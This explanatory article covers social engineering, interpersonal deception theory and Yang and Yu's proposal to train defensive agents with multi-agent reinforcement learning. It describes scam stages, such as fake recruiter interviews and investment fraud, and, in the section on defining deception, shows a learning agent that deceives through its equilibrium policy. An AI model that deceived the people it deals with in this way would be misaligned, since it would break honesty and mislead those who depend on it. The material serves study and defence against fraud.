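# Deception in multi-agent reinforcement learning and the use of interpersonal deception theory against social engineering

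## What are social engineering and multi-agent reinforcement learning, and why combine them?

Social engineering is the practice of getting a person, or a software agent acting for one, to give up information, money or access by deceiving or pressuring them. It exploits the target's trust, whereas other kinds of hacking exploit flaws in code. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and reward in a shared environment, so each program also has to learn about the others. In 2018, *Use of Interpersonal Deception Theory in Counter Social Engineering*, by Grace Hui Yang and Yue Yu, proposed using MARL to train programs that defend against social engineering. The programs would be guided by interpersonal deception theory, which comes from communication research and describes how a deceiver and a target adapt to each other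 in conversation.

### How an attack unfolds

The cryptocurrency investment scam is an ordinary case of social engineering. It can begin with research on the target that uses only public profiles. Yang and Yu describe attackers who collect or infer a person's relationship status, income level and religion from what is already online. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes the later steps. The scammer makes first contact by text message, social media, advertisement or dating app, soon moves the conversation to a messaging platform, and spends a long time building trust. The target meets an investment group whose members pose as industry insiders, sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform and sees fake profits accumulate there. The scammers ask for larger amounts and offer loans to help the target send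 them. When the target tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then disappear with everything.

A social engineering attack usually moves through research, first contact, trust building and a request, though the length of each stage varies a great deal. In bulk phishing, the attacker does little research and combines the other three stages in a single email that poses as a message from a bank or an employer and asks for a password.

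The FBI counted $20.877 billion in reported losses from internet crime in 2025, across just over a million complaints. Cyber-enabled fraud, the category closest to social engineering, accounted for $17.697 billion of that, or about 85%. The category is only a rough match because it also includes sellers who never deliver the goods, and the total excludes unreported losses. Phishing and spoofing drew the most complaints, 191,561, but losses averaged only about $1,100 per complaint. Investment fraud drew 72,984 complaints, with losses averaging roughly $118,500. These averages overstate the difference, since some phishing messages are surely the first step of thefts that the FBI lists under another heading. Still, the more expensive frauds tend to involve a long conversation.

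On October 29, 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using fake job interviews. According to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), which draws on the company's incident report, the groundwork dated from June, when an engineer installed a tampered software tool. Binance caught that intrusion, but by then the attackers knew the engineer's role and the names of colleagues on the team that ran the wallets. In September, someone posing as a project director approached a different engineer through a legitimate job-hunting platform, where the engineer's profile mentioned Binance. KJZZ's *A Binance engineer thought he was interviewing for a job* (2026) recounts that a supposed HR representative then interviewed the engineer and shared personal photos and videos to build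 trust. In a second interview, a supposed chief executive asked the engineer to download a coding assignment, which contained malware, onto a work computer. The attackers still needed an internal AI tool and stolen credentials to reach the wallets. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, an accusation that North Korea rejects. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) cites a researcher who points to years of official warnings about phony interviews.

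### What counts as deception

The fake recruiter plainly deceived the engineer. Saying exactly why takes more care, and the care pays off when the deceiver is a program, because it is then unclear what "believing" or "intending" something would amount to. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, start from a definition by the philosopher Thomas Carson, on which to deceive is intentionally to cause a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. They turn it into a test that looks only at behaviour. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if:

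1. S intends to bring about T's decision;
2. T believes the proposition, and the proposition is false;
3. S does not believe the proposition.

On this account, an agent believes something if it acts as though it knew it to be true and would have acted differently had it known it to be false. An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, so it would have acted differently had the effect already been in place. The Binance engineer held a false belief in this sense, having run the code as one would for a real employer, and would presumably have refused if they had known the truth.

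Ward and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 for escaping attack, plus 1 for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). It scores nothing for lying as such. In one equilibrium (a set of policies from which neither side gains by changing only its own), the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller earns 2 by defending. If it retreated, it would be attacked and earn 1. Because every signaller defends, the target learns nothing from a defence and does best to assume strength, which is right nine times in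 ten. When the signaller is weak, all three conditions of the definition hold. The target acts on the false belief that the signaller is strong, the signaller defended in order to prevent the attack, and the signaller does not count as believing it is strong, because it defends whether or not it is.

The definition excludes honest error. If a tennis umpire with 99% accurate eyesight wrongly calls a ball in, the player ends up with a false belief, but the umpire shares it, so the third condition is not met. The definition also excludes transmission errors. A submarine that truthfully reports a minefield's position over a noisy channel may mislead another submarine without meaning to.

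Philosophers disagree about whether concealment is deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* describes Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's broad view, on which preventing someone from acquiring a true belief is a form of deception. The opposing view is that this only leaves the person ignorant, and that not knowing Estonia's capital differs from thinking it is Riga. The definition by Ward and colleagues fits the narrower view because its second condition requires a false belief. A scammer who hides withdrawal fees is concealing them, and this becomes deception if the target acts as though withdrawals were free as a result.

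Persuading people with true statements is not deception if what they come to believe is also true, but true statements can also deceive by creating false beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an academic who books a restaurant table as "Dr.", hoping the staff will assume the booking is for a wealthier physician. Philosophers call this a palter. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, distinguishes lying from deception because only lying requires an insincere statement. This matters for defence because a fake recruiter could describe a candidate's career accurately to seem genuine, and a tool that checked each sentence for truth would find few false statements.

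Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour does not always reveal what an agent believes or intends, and that their notion of belief is all or nothing, while a real target is often only partly suspicious.

### Learning alone and learning among others

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. For a program that guards someone's inbox, the state might be the conversation so far, and the actions might be to pass a message on, block it or ask the sender a question. The reward could be positive for preventing a theft and negative for turning away an honest sender.

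The agent tries to maximise its total reward over time, usually discounting later rewards. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an attacker sends ten friendly messages before making a request that will earn a reward of 100. With γ = 0.9, that reward is worth about 35 at the outset. With γ = 0.5, it is worth about 0.1, so the agent would have little reason to attempt a long con. Delay also makes it harder to tell which actions earned the reward. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates this with chess, where the reward comes only at the end of the game, after many moves. An attacker similarly has to work out which message won the target over.

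Q-learning is a standard way to learn a policy. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and after each step it corrects that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the agent's current estimate of the value of the best action a′ available there. The bracket is the gap between what the step turned out to be worth and what the agent had expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap each update closes. If the old estimate was 2, the reward was 1, the best next value is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, then the step was worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, the gap is 3.5, and the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.35. The agent usually picks the action with the highest Q in its current state, but sometimes picks one at random to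 explore.

Reinforcement learning works best when the environment is stationary, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same chances of leading to the same results. When several agents act together, the next state and each agent's reward depend on what all of them do. If the others are learning too, the environment looks non-stationary to each agent even though the rules never change. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where paper is the best reply to an opponent who always plays rock, but stops being the best as the opponent learns. Researchers also call this the moving target problem for that reason.

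A Q-learner can be slow to adapt when its opponent changes strategy. Suppose one playing rock-paper-scissors scores 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, treats each round as a separate game, and has settled on paper against an opponent who always plays rock. Its estimates are 1 for paper and 0 for rock. The opponent now switches to scissors. With α = 0.1, the estimate for paper falls to 0.8, then to 0.62, and takes seven straight losses to drop below zero, at which point the learner tries rock. The textbook remedy for noisy estimates slows adaptation further. To guarantee that the estimates settle, α is supposed to shrink over time, for instance as 1/t on the t-th trial, which makes the estimate a plain average of past results. A learner that had won 1,000 rounds with paper would then need 1,000 losses to bring its average down to zero. Updating this slowly makes sense against random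 noise, but an opponent who is watching the learner can exploit it.

An agent's expected return can change when other agents update their policies, even if its own policy stays fixed. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out, the convergence guarantees of ordinary single-agent algorithms therefore no longer hold. *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that past interactions also lose relevance as the other agents' policies evolve, so an agent needs more interactions to stay up to date. The problem gets worse, according to Maisonhaute and colleagues, the less the agents know about one another's policies, and a social engineer takes pains to hide theirs.

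### The 2018 proposal

Yang and Yu proposed modeling attackers and defenders as two opposing teams of learning agents. The defenders would be trained to detect attacks, intervene, and send messages to investigate the attacker. Designers would use interpersonal deception theory to choose many of the conversational features to build into the agents' states and actions, such as how complete, direct and clear the messages are, or how much suspicion, arousal and mental effort the sender shows. They would add what they could gather about the people involved and their networks of friends. David Buller and Judee Burgoon published interpersonal deception theory in 1996. They use "interactive deception" to mean deception in two-way conversation, and "interactive deception theory" is a loose name for their theory.

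The reason for combining them is that social engineering attacks have changed. According to Yang and Yu, early attacks mostly copied the look of a trusted website, but later attackers began to imitate the behaviour of a trusted person, chatting with victims to gain their trust before extracting information. In these conversations, each side's next move depends on the other's last one, which is the kind of interaction that multi-agent models are designed to represent.

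Defences at the time included awareness training and automated detection. Awareness training depended on users making better decisions, and Yang and Yu wanted to relieve users of the burden of protecting themselves. Automated detection relied mainly on classifiers, programs that label an email or website as honest or malicious from features such as its web address, its wording or a request for a password. A classifier that judges single messages has little evidence to use while the attacker is still being friendly and asking for nothing. Its rule also stays the same until someone retrains it, so an attacker whose messages fail can reword them in the meantime. Developers can address both weaknesses by giving a classifier whole conversations and retraining it often, but a classifier alone cannot reply to the sender and learn from the answer, as a learning agent could. Yang and Yu proposed the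 idea in a position paper, without training an agent or running an experiment. The closest earlier work they could name was a 2003 method by Bikramjit Banerjee and Jing Peng for countering deception among learning agents in games.

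## What does interpersonal deception theory claim, and has it held up?

For decades, most experiments on lying kept the liar and the judge apart. A sender recorded true and false statements, and a judge later watched the tape and guessed which were which. Researchers in this field speak of "senders" and "receivers" because a sender may be honest. Buller and Burgoon thought that this design left out much of what happens when one person deceives another in conversation. In *Interpersonal Deception* (1994), they objected that even experimenters who let the two sides meet often gave the receiver a fixed list of questions and limited the deceiver to replies of a word or two. Burgoon and Buller compared real conversation to a game of moves and countermoves.

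Their definition of deception is looser than the one by Ward and colleagues. It requires only that the sender deliberately try to give the receiver beliefs the sender thinks are false, so an attempt counts even if it fails. In some of their experiments, evasive answers and omissions count too.

### From first contact to verdict

The theory's 1996 version has 18 propositions, which cover a conversation from before it starts until after it ends. According to the first two, what both sides think and do depends on how interactive the channel is and on their relationship. *Does Participation Affect Deception Success?* (Burgoon, Buller and Floyd, 2001) lists four main properties of interactivity: each person's words respond to the other's, feedback changes the course of the exchange, both people send as well as receive, and replies come at once. A phone call has all four properties, and a recorded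 announcement has none.

The next group of propositions covers what the deceiver and the target bring to the conversation. Suppose a fake recruiter is about to interview an engineer by video. The recruiter has a goal, some skill and some fear of being caught. The engineer expects honesty, as people generally do in live conversation and with those they like, and the more honesty a target expects, the less the deceiver has to fear. But a friend, though inclined to trust the deceiver, also knows their habits and history, so the theory predicts that someone deceiving a friend will worry more, work harder at the deception and unintentionally show more signs of it.

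Once the conversation starts, the deceiver's deliberate actions, which the theory calls strategic behaviour, are of three kinds. Managing information means controlling how complete, clear, direct, relevant and personal the answers are, so the recruiter might stay vague about who runs the company. Managing behaviour means suppressing signs of nerves, and managing image means seeming pleasant and poised. The theory calls involuntary signs, such as fidgeting, hesitation, a tense voice or a flicker of displeasure, nonstrategic behaviour, and others call them leakage. They occur partly because the deceiver has to invent a story while also listening and taking turns. Too much control can also backfire, since a person who is very stiff or very vague looks odd.

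The target begins with a truth bias, a tendency to judge messages honest whether or not they are, and becomes suspicious if the deceiver departs too far from what the target expected. The target shows suspicion partly on purpose, as in a follow-up question, and partly by accident, as in a change of tone. The deceiver notices and reacts with more management and also more leakage. The theory predicts that management will outweigh leakage over time, as the deceiver reads the target's reactions, repairs what went badly and settles into a comfortable rhythm, helped by people's tendency to match each other's manner. Targets can even help the deceiver by filling gaps in the story with plausible explanations of their own.

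According to the last two propositions, the target's judgement of the deceiver's honesty depends on any remaining suspicion, truth bias, skill at reading people and how the deceiver behaved towards the end. The deceiver judges success by how suspicious the target seemed. *Deceptive realities*, by Burgoon, Buller and colleagues, uses the theory to explain why the deceiver, the target and an observer can come away with different views of the same conversation.

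### An experiment with suspicious interviewers

Burgoon and Buller put 240 students into pairs, 63 of friends and 57 of strangers, for interviews about personal values. The interviewee responded to statements such as "I would never think of letting someone else be blamed for my wrongdoings". Every interviewee was honest for the first five questions. After that, half of them lied as convincingly as they could.

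The experimenters also tried to make some interviewers suspicious. They told one group that an assistant would walk through the next room if the partner did not seem to be giving straight answers. They told another that the walk meant the partner had already lied, and that people who lie once are likely to lie again. A third group heard neither explanation. The assistant walked through after the fifth question, just as the lying began.

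Interviewers thought that liars gave shorter answers, avoided eye contact more and made a poorer impression. Trained coders then rated the interviewees' body language on 7-point scales at two moments, two minutes apart. At first, liars seemed less relaxed than honest interviewees (4.48 against 4.70) and less pleasant (4.36 against 4.68). Two minutes later, the gaps had shrunk to 4.75 against 4.79 for relaxation and 4.57 against 4.69 for pleasantness. This fits the prediction that leakage fades, but the differences are small, and the coders did not agree closely about who was relaxed. Despite the liars' recovery, interviewers still rated them less favourably at the end.

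*Interpersonal Deception* (Burgoon, Buller and colleagues, 1995) reported that participants perceived suspicion when it was present. Suspicion showed in the interviewers' nonverbal behaviour and changed how the interviewees behaved. Moderately and highly suspicious interviewers showed their suspicion differently. These results support the middle steps of the theory, in which suspicion shows and the sender notices and adapts.

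One reservation is that the attempt to create high suspicion only partly worked. Interviewers rated their own suspicion at 3.05 when they had heard no warning, 4.02 in the moderate-suspicion group and 3.70 in the group meant to be most suspicious. A more important reservation is that suspicion did not change the difference between liars and honest people in the body language that coders rated. If honest people react to doubt much as liars do, an interviewer can learn little from seeing someone react.

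The interviewers' own impressions were less uniform. Friends seemed vaguest when lying under moderate suspicion (3.48) and least vague when lying under high suspicion (2.02), possibly because high suspicion made friends feel they had to make the lie concrete. Partners also seemed to match each other's level of relaxation less when a liar met a suspicious interviewer (a correlation of −0.09) than in honest interviews without suspicion (0.51). With about 20 pairs in each condition, this difference is only suggestive.

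Burgoon and Buller did not measure how accurately interviewers detected lies, because they had warned some interviewers and not others. The experiment therefore shows that deceivers adapt, but not whether adapting helps them avoid detection. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024) notes that people typically refrain from accusing others of dishonesty, so targets outside a laboratory may give deceivers less to adapt to.

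### Dialogue against monologue

In a 2001 experiment, Burgoon and colleagues tested whether conversation gives the deceiver an advantage. They recruited 64 students, half of whom came with a friend of the same sex, and paired the rest with strangers. One person in each pair was the sender and talked about four topics, including a recent mistake and their most unpleasant job. The researchers marked the topic cards to show the sender when to give less than the whole truth, by lying, evading or leaving things out. Each sender was honest on two topics and deceptive on two, and half the senders began with the deceptive pair. The receivers knew nothing about this and were told to keep the interaction flowing smoothly.

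In the dialogue condition, both people discussed each topic and could ask questions. In the monologue condition, the sender went through all the topics while the receiver listened. Afterwards, both watched the video of one honest and one deceptive answer and rated the sender's performance from 1 to 7. Coders rated the sender's body language separately.

| Rating of the sender | Dialogue, honest | Dialogue, deceptive | Monologue, honest | Monologue, deceptive |
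|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of information and speech, by the receiver | 5.27 | 5.26 | 5.03 | 4.57 |
| Handling of information and speech, by the sender | 5.14 | 4.35 | 4.75 | 3.91 |
| Involvement in the conversation, by coders | 5.38 | 5.17 | 4.48 | 4.22 |

The first row is the best evidence for the theory. Receivers found deceptive answers less clear, complete and fluent than honest ones in monologue, but saw practically no difference in dialogue. The interaction effect behind this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and it was one of many tests.

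The other two rows suggest that dialogue changed how receivers saw the deception more than it changed the deception itself. Senders thought they had done much worse when deceiving, by about the same margin in both formats, and coders saw involvement drop by a similar amount in each. Conversation made senders livelier whether or not they were honest. Receivers were busy with their own side of the conversation, so they may have had less attention for flaws that senders and coders noticed.

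Dialogue led strangers to mirror each other's posture and gestures more than monologue did, but it made no such difference to friends, perhaps because their habits with each other were too settled for a short experiment to change. Friends did report more rapport in dialogue (5.14 against 4.68). They also fared worst in monologue, where receivers thought their performance deteriorated as they went on. Despite these differences, friends and strangers were about equally accurate at detecting deception.

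For social engineering, the most important result is how accurately receivers judged truthfulness, and here the evidence for the theory is weak. Receivers rated how truthful each answer was from 0 to 10, senders rated their own answers the same way, and the error was the difference between the two ratings. The errors tended in the direction the theory predicts, with receivers doing worst when a dialogue opened with deception. But the two tests of whether the format made a difference were not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.077 and p = 0.093). Burgoon and colleagues also found no evidence that deceivers in dialogue gained an extra advantage over time. Their summary states that dialogue made detection less accurate, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

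Receivers misjudged deceptive answers far more than honest ones. When the sender began honestly, the average errors on the four topics were 2.46, 2.30, 4.59 and 4.89. When the sender began with deception, they were 5.50, 5.97, 1.72 and 1.36. We would expect this pattern if people believe most of what they hear.

The experiment's measure of error may have hidden a real effect of dialogue, because senders in dialogue seem to have told milder lies. By their own ratings, their honest and deceptive answers differed by 6.05 points, compared with 7.65 in monologue. A receiver who rated every answer 8 would be off by 6 points when the sender's own rating was 2 but by only 4 when it was 4, without having noticed anything in either case. Burgoon and colleagues recognised the problem and suggested using trained assistants as senders to hold the amount of deception constant. They also suggested that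 conversation may draw more of the truth out of deceivers, which would help a target.

### A theory without a central mechanism

In 1996, the psychologist Bella DePaulo and her coauthors Ansfield and Bell granted that the 18 propositions thoroughly describe the course of a deceptive conversation. But they objected that the theory has no central mechanism from which the propositions follow, and poses no puzzle that such a mechanism would solve. Buller and Burgoon answered that they had never meant to offer a single mechanism. They wanted a broad account of deception as communication that allowed for several causes at once.

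That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the theory hard to refute. For example, the theory claims that suspicion increases both strategic and nonstrategic behaviour, so it fits a suspected liar who becomes smoother as well as one who becomes more nervous. Several other propositions specify only that one thing varies with another, not by how much. The theory therefore gives the designer of a learning agent a good list of what to watch, but the designer will have to find out from data how one move changes the probability of the next.

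The theory makes two testable predictions, that deceivers perform better as a conversation goes on and that interactivity helps them succeed. Its most persistent critic, the communication researcher Timothy Levine, challenged the second.

### Truth-default theory

*Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (Levine, 2014) puts much less weight on performance. It holds that people believe what others tell them unless a trigger, such as a statement that contradicts something they know, prompts them to doubt it. This is usually sensible, since most communication is honest and checking everything would be exhausting, but it leaves people open to the occasional lie. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) gives an example from psychology laboratories, where researchers often have an assistant pose as another participant. The real participants almost never suspect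 it, so their accuracy at detecting this lie is close to zero.

When an experiment asks people to judge honesty, the request itself is the trigger, and people do slightly better than chance. A 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and DePaulo combined 206 studies with 24,483 judges. *In their own words* (2023) reports that the judges were right 54% of the time on average, recognising 61% of truths and 47% of lies. Levine calls this difference in accuracy the veracity effect.

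*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011), in which Maria Hartwig and Bond combined the results of many studies, found that people fail to detect lies mainly because the behavioural signs are weak, rather than because they look for the wrong ones. Hartwig and Bond therefore argue that making liars and honest people behave more differently will improve lie detection more than teaching judges which signs are valid. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, suspects that judges score a few points above chance only because a small number of terrible liars give themselves away to nearly everybody. Most other people lie fairly well, and some honest people seem shifty, so judges keep getting them wrong.

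Hee Sun Park and Levine turned the veracity effect into a formula for overall accuracy, known as the Park–Levine model. Let t be the share of truths that people judge correctly, l the share of lies that they judge correctly, and b the base rate, meaning the share of all messages that are lies. Then

accuracy = t(1 − b) + l·b

Suppose people judge 70% of truths and 40% of lies correctly. If half of all messages are lies, their accuracy is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 55%, close to the usual laboratory result. If only 1% are lies, their accuracy rises to 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 69.7%, although they are no better at spotting lies. Among 10,000 messages, they would miss 60 of the 100 lies and wrongly doubt 2,970 honest messages. Someone who believed every message would be 99% accurate without detecting any lies. The near-100% accuracy that *Contextual considerations for deception production and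 detection in forensic interviews* (2023) describes in settings where deception is very rare therefore does not by itself show that people there are good at detecting lies.

The formula also shows that general suspicion can lower overall accuracy when lies are rare. Levine reports that suspicion makes people better at judging lies and worse at judging truths, and that the two changes cancel out in the usual experiments. Say suspicion raises accuracy on lies (l) from 40% to 50% and lowers accuracy on truths (t) from 70% to 60%. With equal numbers of truths and lies, overall accuracy stays at 55%. With 1% lies, it falls from 69.7% to 59.9%, because nearly all the messages are honest. Suspicion could still be worthwhile if one missed lie costs a person their savings, but overall accuracy does not measure that loss.

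Truth bias is hard to overcome by warning people. In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations* (2014), three groups of raters heard beforehand that 20%, 50% or 80% of the speakers would be honest, then gave running judgments while each person spoke. The warning influenced their early judgments, but all three groups drifted towards belief as the statement continued. By the end, even those who expected mostly lies showed no bias towards calling people liars. Personality may matter less than one would think. Earlier research reviewed in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (2025) found that trusting people believe more of what they hear but are neither better nor worse at telling lies from truths.

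Not all researchers accept that belief is a default. Levine and Street's *Lie–truth judgments* compares truth-default theory with a rival, the adaptive lie detector account, on which people reason from whatever information they have in a roughly Bayesian way. On that view, people lean towards belief because honesty is usually more likely than deception. The two accounts lead to many of the same predictions about behaviour.

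### The dispute over interactivity

If truth bias and base rates explain accuracy, taking part in the conversation should make little difference to how accurate a judge is. Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the proportion of lies in three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 participants, in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (2014). Accuracy rose in a straight line as the share of honest messages increased, as the formula predicts. The average correlation was 0.61, a large effect for this kind of research, and the effect appeared whether judges took part or only watched.

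Burgoon (2015), in *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model*, replied that the model describes accuracy without explaining it. Burgoon also argued that Levine and colleagues had misrepresented interpersonal deception theory and misunderstood what makes deception interactive, which made their test of it invalid. Burgoon added that the theory could explain the same results in its own way, and that in other data receivers' judgments rose and fell with how deceptive the messages actually were.

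Park and Levine (2015), in *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, narrowed the disagreement to whether receivers are sensitive to a sender's honesty at all and whether interactivity alters the effects of truth bias and base rates. They reanalysed Burgoon's own data from interactive experiments and concluded that receivers are insensitive to honesty in conversation, as they are elsewhere.

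Burgoon is right about the formula. Overall accuracy is always the weighted average of accuracy on truths (t) and accuracy on lies (l), so the equation would still hold, with a smaller l, if conversation made people very bad at spotting lies. Park and Levine also claim that t is larger than l and that neither changes much from one setting to another. Unlike the formula, that claim could have turned out false, but the evidence so far favours it.

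However, comparing participants with observers does not test all of Burgoon's theory, because observers also watch a sender who gets feedback and can adapt to it. If observers and participants are equally accurate, then taking part does not dull the receiver's judgment much, but the sender may still gain from having someone to respond to. Testing that requires comparing senders who converse with senders who do not. The 2001 experiment made this comparison but was too small to settle the matter.

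Both sides can cite the 1994 interviews on sensitivity to deception. Interviewers rated liars as more deceitful than honest interviewees (3.38 against 2.69), so they detected some difference. But the gap was modest, and far too small to rely on when a stranger asks for a password.

### Why a question can make people more trusting

Suspicious people ask questions, but this often works against them. Receivers are more likely to believe a sender who has been questioned, but no more likely to be right about whether the sender is lying. Levine calls this the probing effect and describes it as quite robust.

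Interpersonal deception theory explains the probing effect by the sender's behaviour: senders take a question as a sign that the target has doubts, so they try to look honest. Burgoon and Buller cite a 1989 experiment in which deceivers who faced probing questions made more eye contact and kept their faces more animated than honest people did. But the sender's behaviour cannot explain why the effect also appears when the answers are identical and the only difference is whether judges hear someone ask the question. Levine and Steven McCornack proposed that judges use a mental shortcut, presumably something like assuming that a story which has survived questioning must be sound. Both explanations could be true in a real conversation, and the combined effect would make the target easier to deceive.

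The probing effect comes from the act of questioning itself, but Levine says well-chosen questions can improve accuracy. Useful questions produce different information depending on whether the person is honest. A caller would answer yes to "Are you really from the bank?" whether or not it was true. If the person called instead asks for a reference number and checks it by calling the bank's published number, the result does not depend on how convincing the caller sounds.

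In everyday life, people discover most lies afterwards, through evidence or a confession, and very few by watching the liar's behaviour at the time. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) describes Levine's case for "active detection", which relies on motives, evidence and confessions instead of demeanour. Levine maintains that people who can check facts, weigh motives and draw on what they already know do much better than the 54% accuracy found in laboratory studies. Interpersonal deception theory has less to offer here because it concentrates on how the exchange unfolds, while the evidence that exposes a liar often comes from outside the conversation.

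### From talk to text

Both theories grew out of research on speech, much of it face to face, but a great deal of social engineering happens in writing. Several parts of the process can still happen in a chat, where an attacker can be vague, stay friendly, read the target's replies for signs of doubt and change course. By interpersonal deception theory's criteria, a bulk phishing email resembles the monologue condition and a live chat resembles the dialogue. If the 2001 findings carry over, an attacker would look more credible in the chat. That is a substantial extrapolation, because the students in that experiment talked briefly about harmless topics on the experimenters' instructions, with no money at stake, and a scam can run for months.

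Text removes gaze, posture and tone of voice, and with them most of the leakage that the theory describes. Those signs are weak, so the target loses less than one might expect. The attacker gains more, because the theory attributes leakage partly to the strain of performing in real time, and someone who can spend ten minutes on a reply, or rewrite it, is under much less strain. The theory therefore predicts that slower replies have opposing effects. They make the exchange less interactive, which should hurt the deceiver, but they also leave time for planning, which should help.

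Researchers who studied spontaneous lying in an online game in 2014 and 2015 found that deceivers differed from honest players in features such as response delay and wordiness. But knowing the verbal signs of lying may not help people detect it. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, asked 246 people which signs they thought gave liars away, then had them judge true and false stories from people's lives, presented as audio, video or a written transcript. Participants with more accurate beliefs about verbal signs found the true stories slightly more credible but were no better at detecting the false ones.

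Text chat also usually differs from ordinary face-to-face talk in identification and retrievability, which Burgoon and colleagues list among the features that can affect interactivity. The target can't see who the attacker is, which gives the attacker a large advantage, but the target has a record of every message, which spoken conversation doesn't normally leave. The target, or software working for them, can use that record to find contradictions between today's message and one from three weeks ago, or to look up a company name the attacker mentioned.

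## How can a deceptive conversation be modelled as a game between learning agents?

Interpersonal deception theory describes a conversation in ordinary words, but a learning agent needs states, actions, probabilities and rewards. Yang and Yu translate the theory into a stochastic game, a model in which the players' joint actions determine their rewards and the probability of each next state. A stochastic game with only one player is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

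### Yang and Yu's model

The game has six parts. With 1 standing for the attackers and 2 for the defenders, they are (S, A₁, A₂, f, R₁, R₂).

- S is the set of states. A state might record that a stranger and a target have exchanged ten friendly messages and that the stranger has asked for nothing yet.
- A₁ is the set of attacker actions. Yang and Yu mention searching for a name and collecting background on a person.
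- A₂ is the set of defender actions, which could include warning the target or asking the sender a question.
- f gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and what both sides do.
- R₁ and R₂ are the reward functions of the two sides.

Each side looks for the policy that earns it the most discounted reward over time, given what the other side does.

Yang and Yu define each side's reward as a function of the current state, that side's own action and the next state. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the more usual definition, in which every player's reward depends on everyone's actions. The difference matters little over many steps, because the next state can record whether the defender blocked the attack. It matters more in a game with only one step, which is the case Yang and Yu go on to write out.

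In the one-step game each side has two actions, and every reward is 1 or −1. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Yang and Yu don't name the actions, so suppose that the attacker contacts the target by email or by phone, and that the defender can guard only one of the two. The attacker's reward comes first in each cell:

| | Defender guards email | Defender guards phone |
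|---|---|---|
| Attacker emails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Attacker phones | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Game theorists call this game matching pennies. Yang and Yu assume that both sides are naive Q-learners. A one-step game has no later states or rewards, so the Q-learning rule shrinks to

Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + α r

Each learner then takes whichever action has the higher value.

### Why these learners never settle

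In an example where the learning rate α is 0.1 and all values start at zero, both sides begin with email. The attacker loses the first round, so its value for email drops to −0.1 and it switches to the phone. The defender, still guarding email, loses the second round and switches to the phone as well. The attacker then loses twice before its value for the phone falls below its value for email, and it goes back to email. The defender loses the next two rounds and switches back to email too, so both sides are on email again in round seven.

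The agents cannot settle on fixed actions. If both kept repeating the same actions, one would lose every round, and its value for that action would fall towards −1. Its value for the other action would stay unchanged, above −1, so the losing agent would eventually switch.

The game has an equilibrium, but it requires both sides to randomise. If the attacker emails with probability p, the defender's expected payoff is 2p − 1 for guarding email and 1 − 2p for guarding the phone. These are equal only when p is one half, and the same calculation for the attacker shows that the defender must also guard each channel with probability one half. A learner that always takes its highest-valued action can't represent this policy. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, concludes that such a learner will cycle for as long as it trains, whatever its settings, and warns that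 a flat learning curve in this situation is a sign of cycling, not convergence. Occasional random exploration doesn't help much, since the learner still takes its highest-valued action most of the time. Even if the defender guards each channel about half the time over a whole cycle, an attacker who has worked out the pattern can predict which one it will guard next.

One solution is to make the choice random, so that the learner favours actions it values more highly but never chooses one with certainty. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) gives a theorem by Leslie and Collins that two such learners converge in repeated zero-sum games, though not always exactly to the equilibrium. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) tested an asymmetric version of matching pennies, whose equilibrium mixes the actions one-third to two-thirds, and found that learners approached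 this equilibrium as their exploration rate fell towards zero. In Yang and Yu's symmetrical game, the randomness causes no error because both actions have the same value when each is played half the time.

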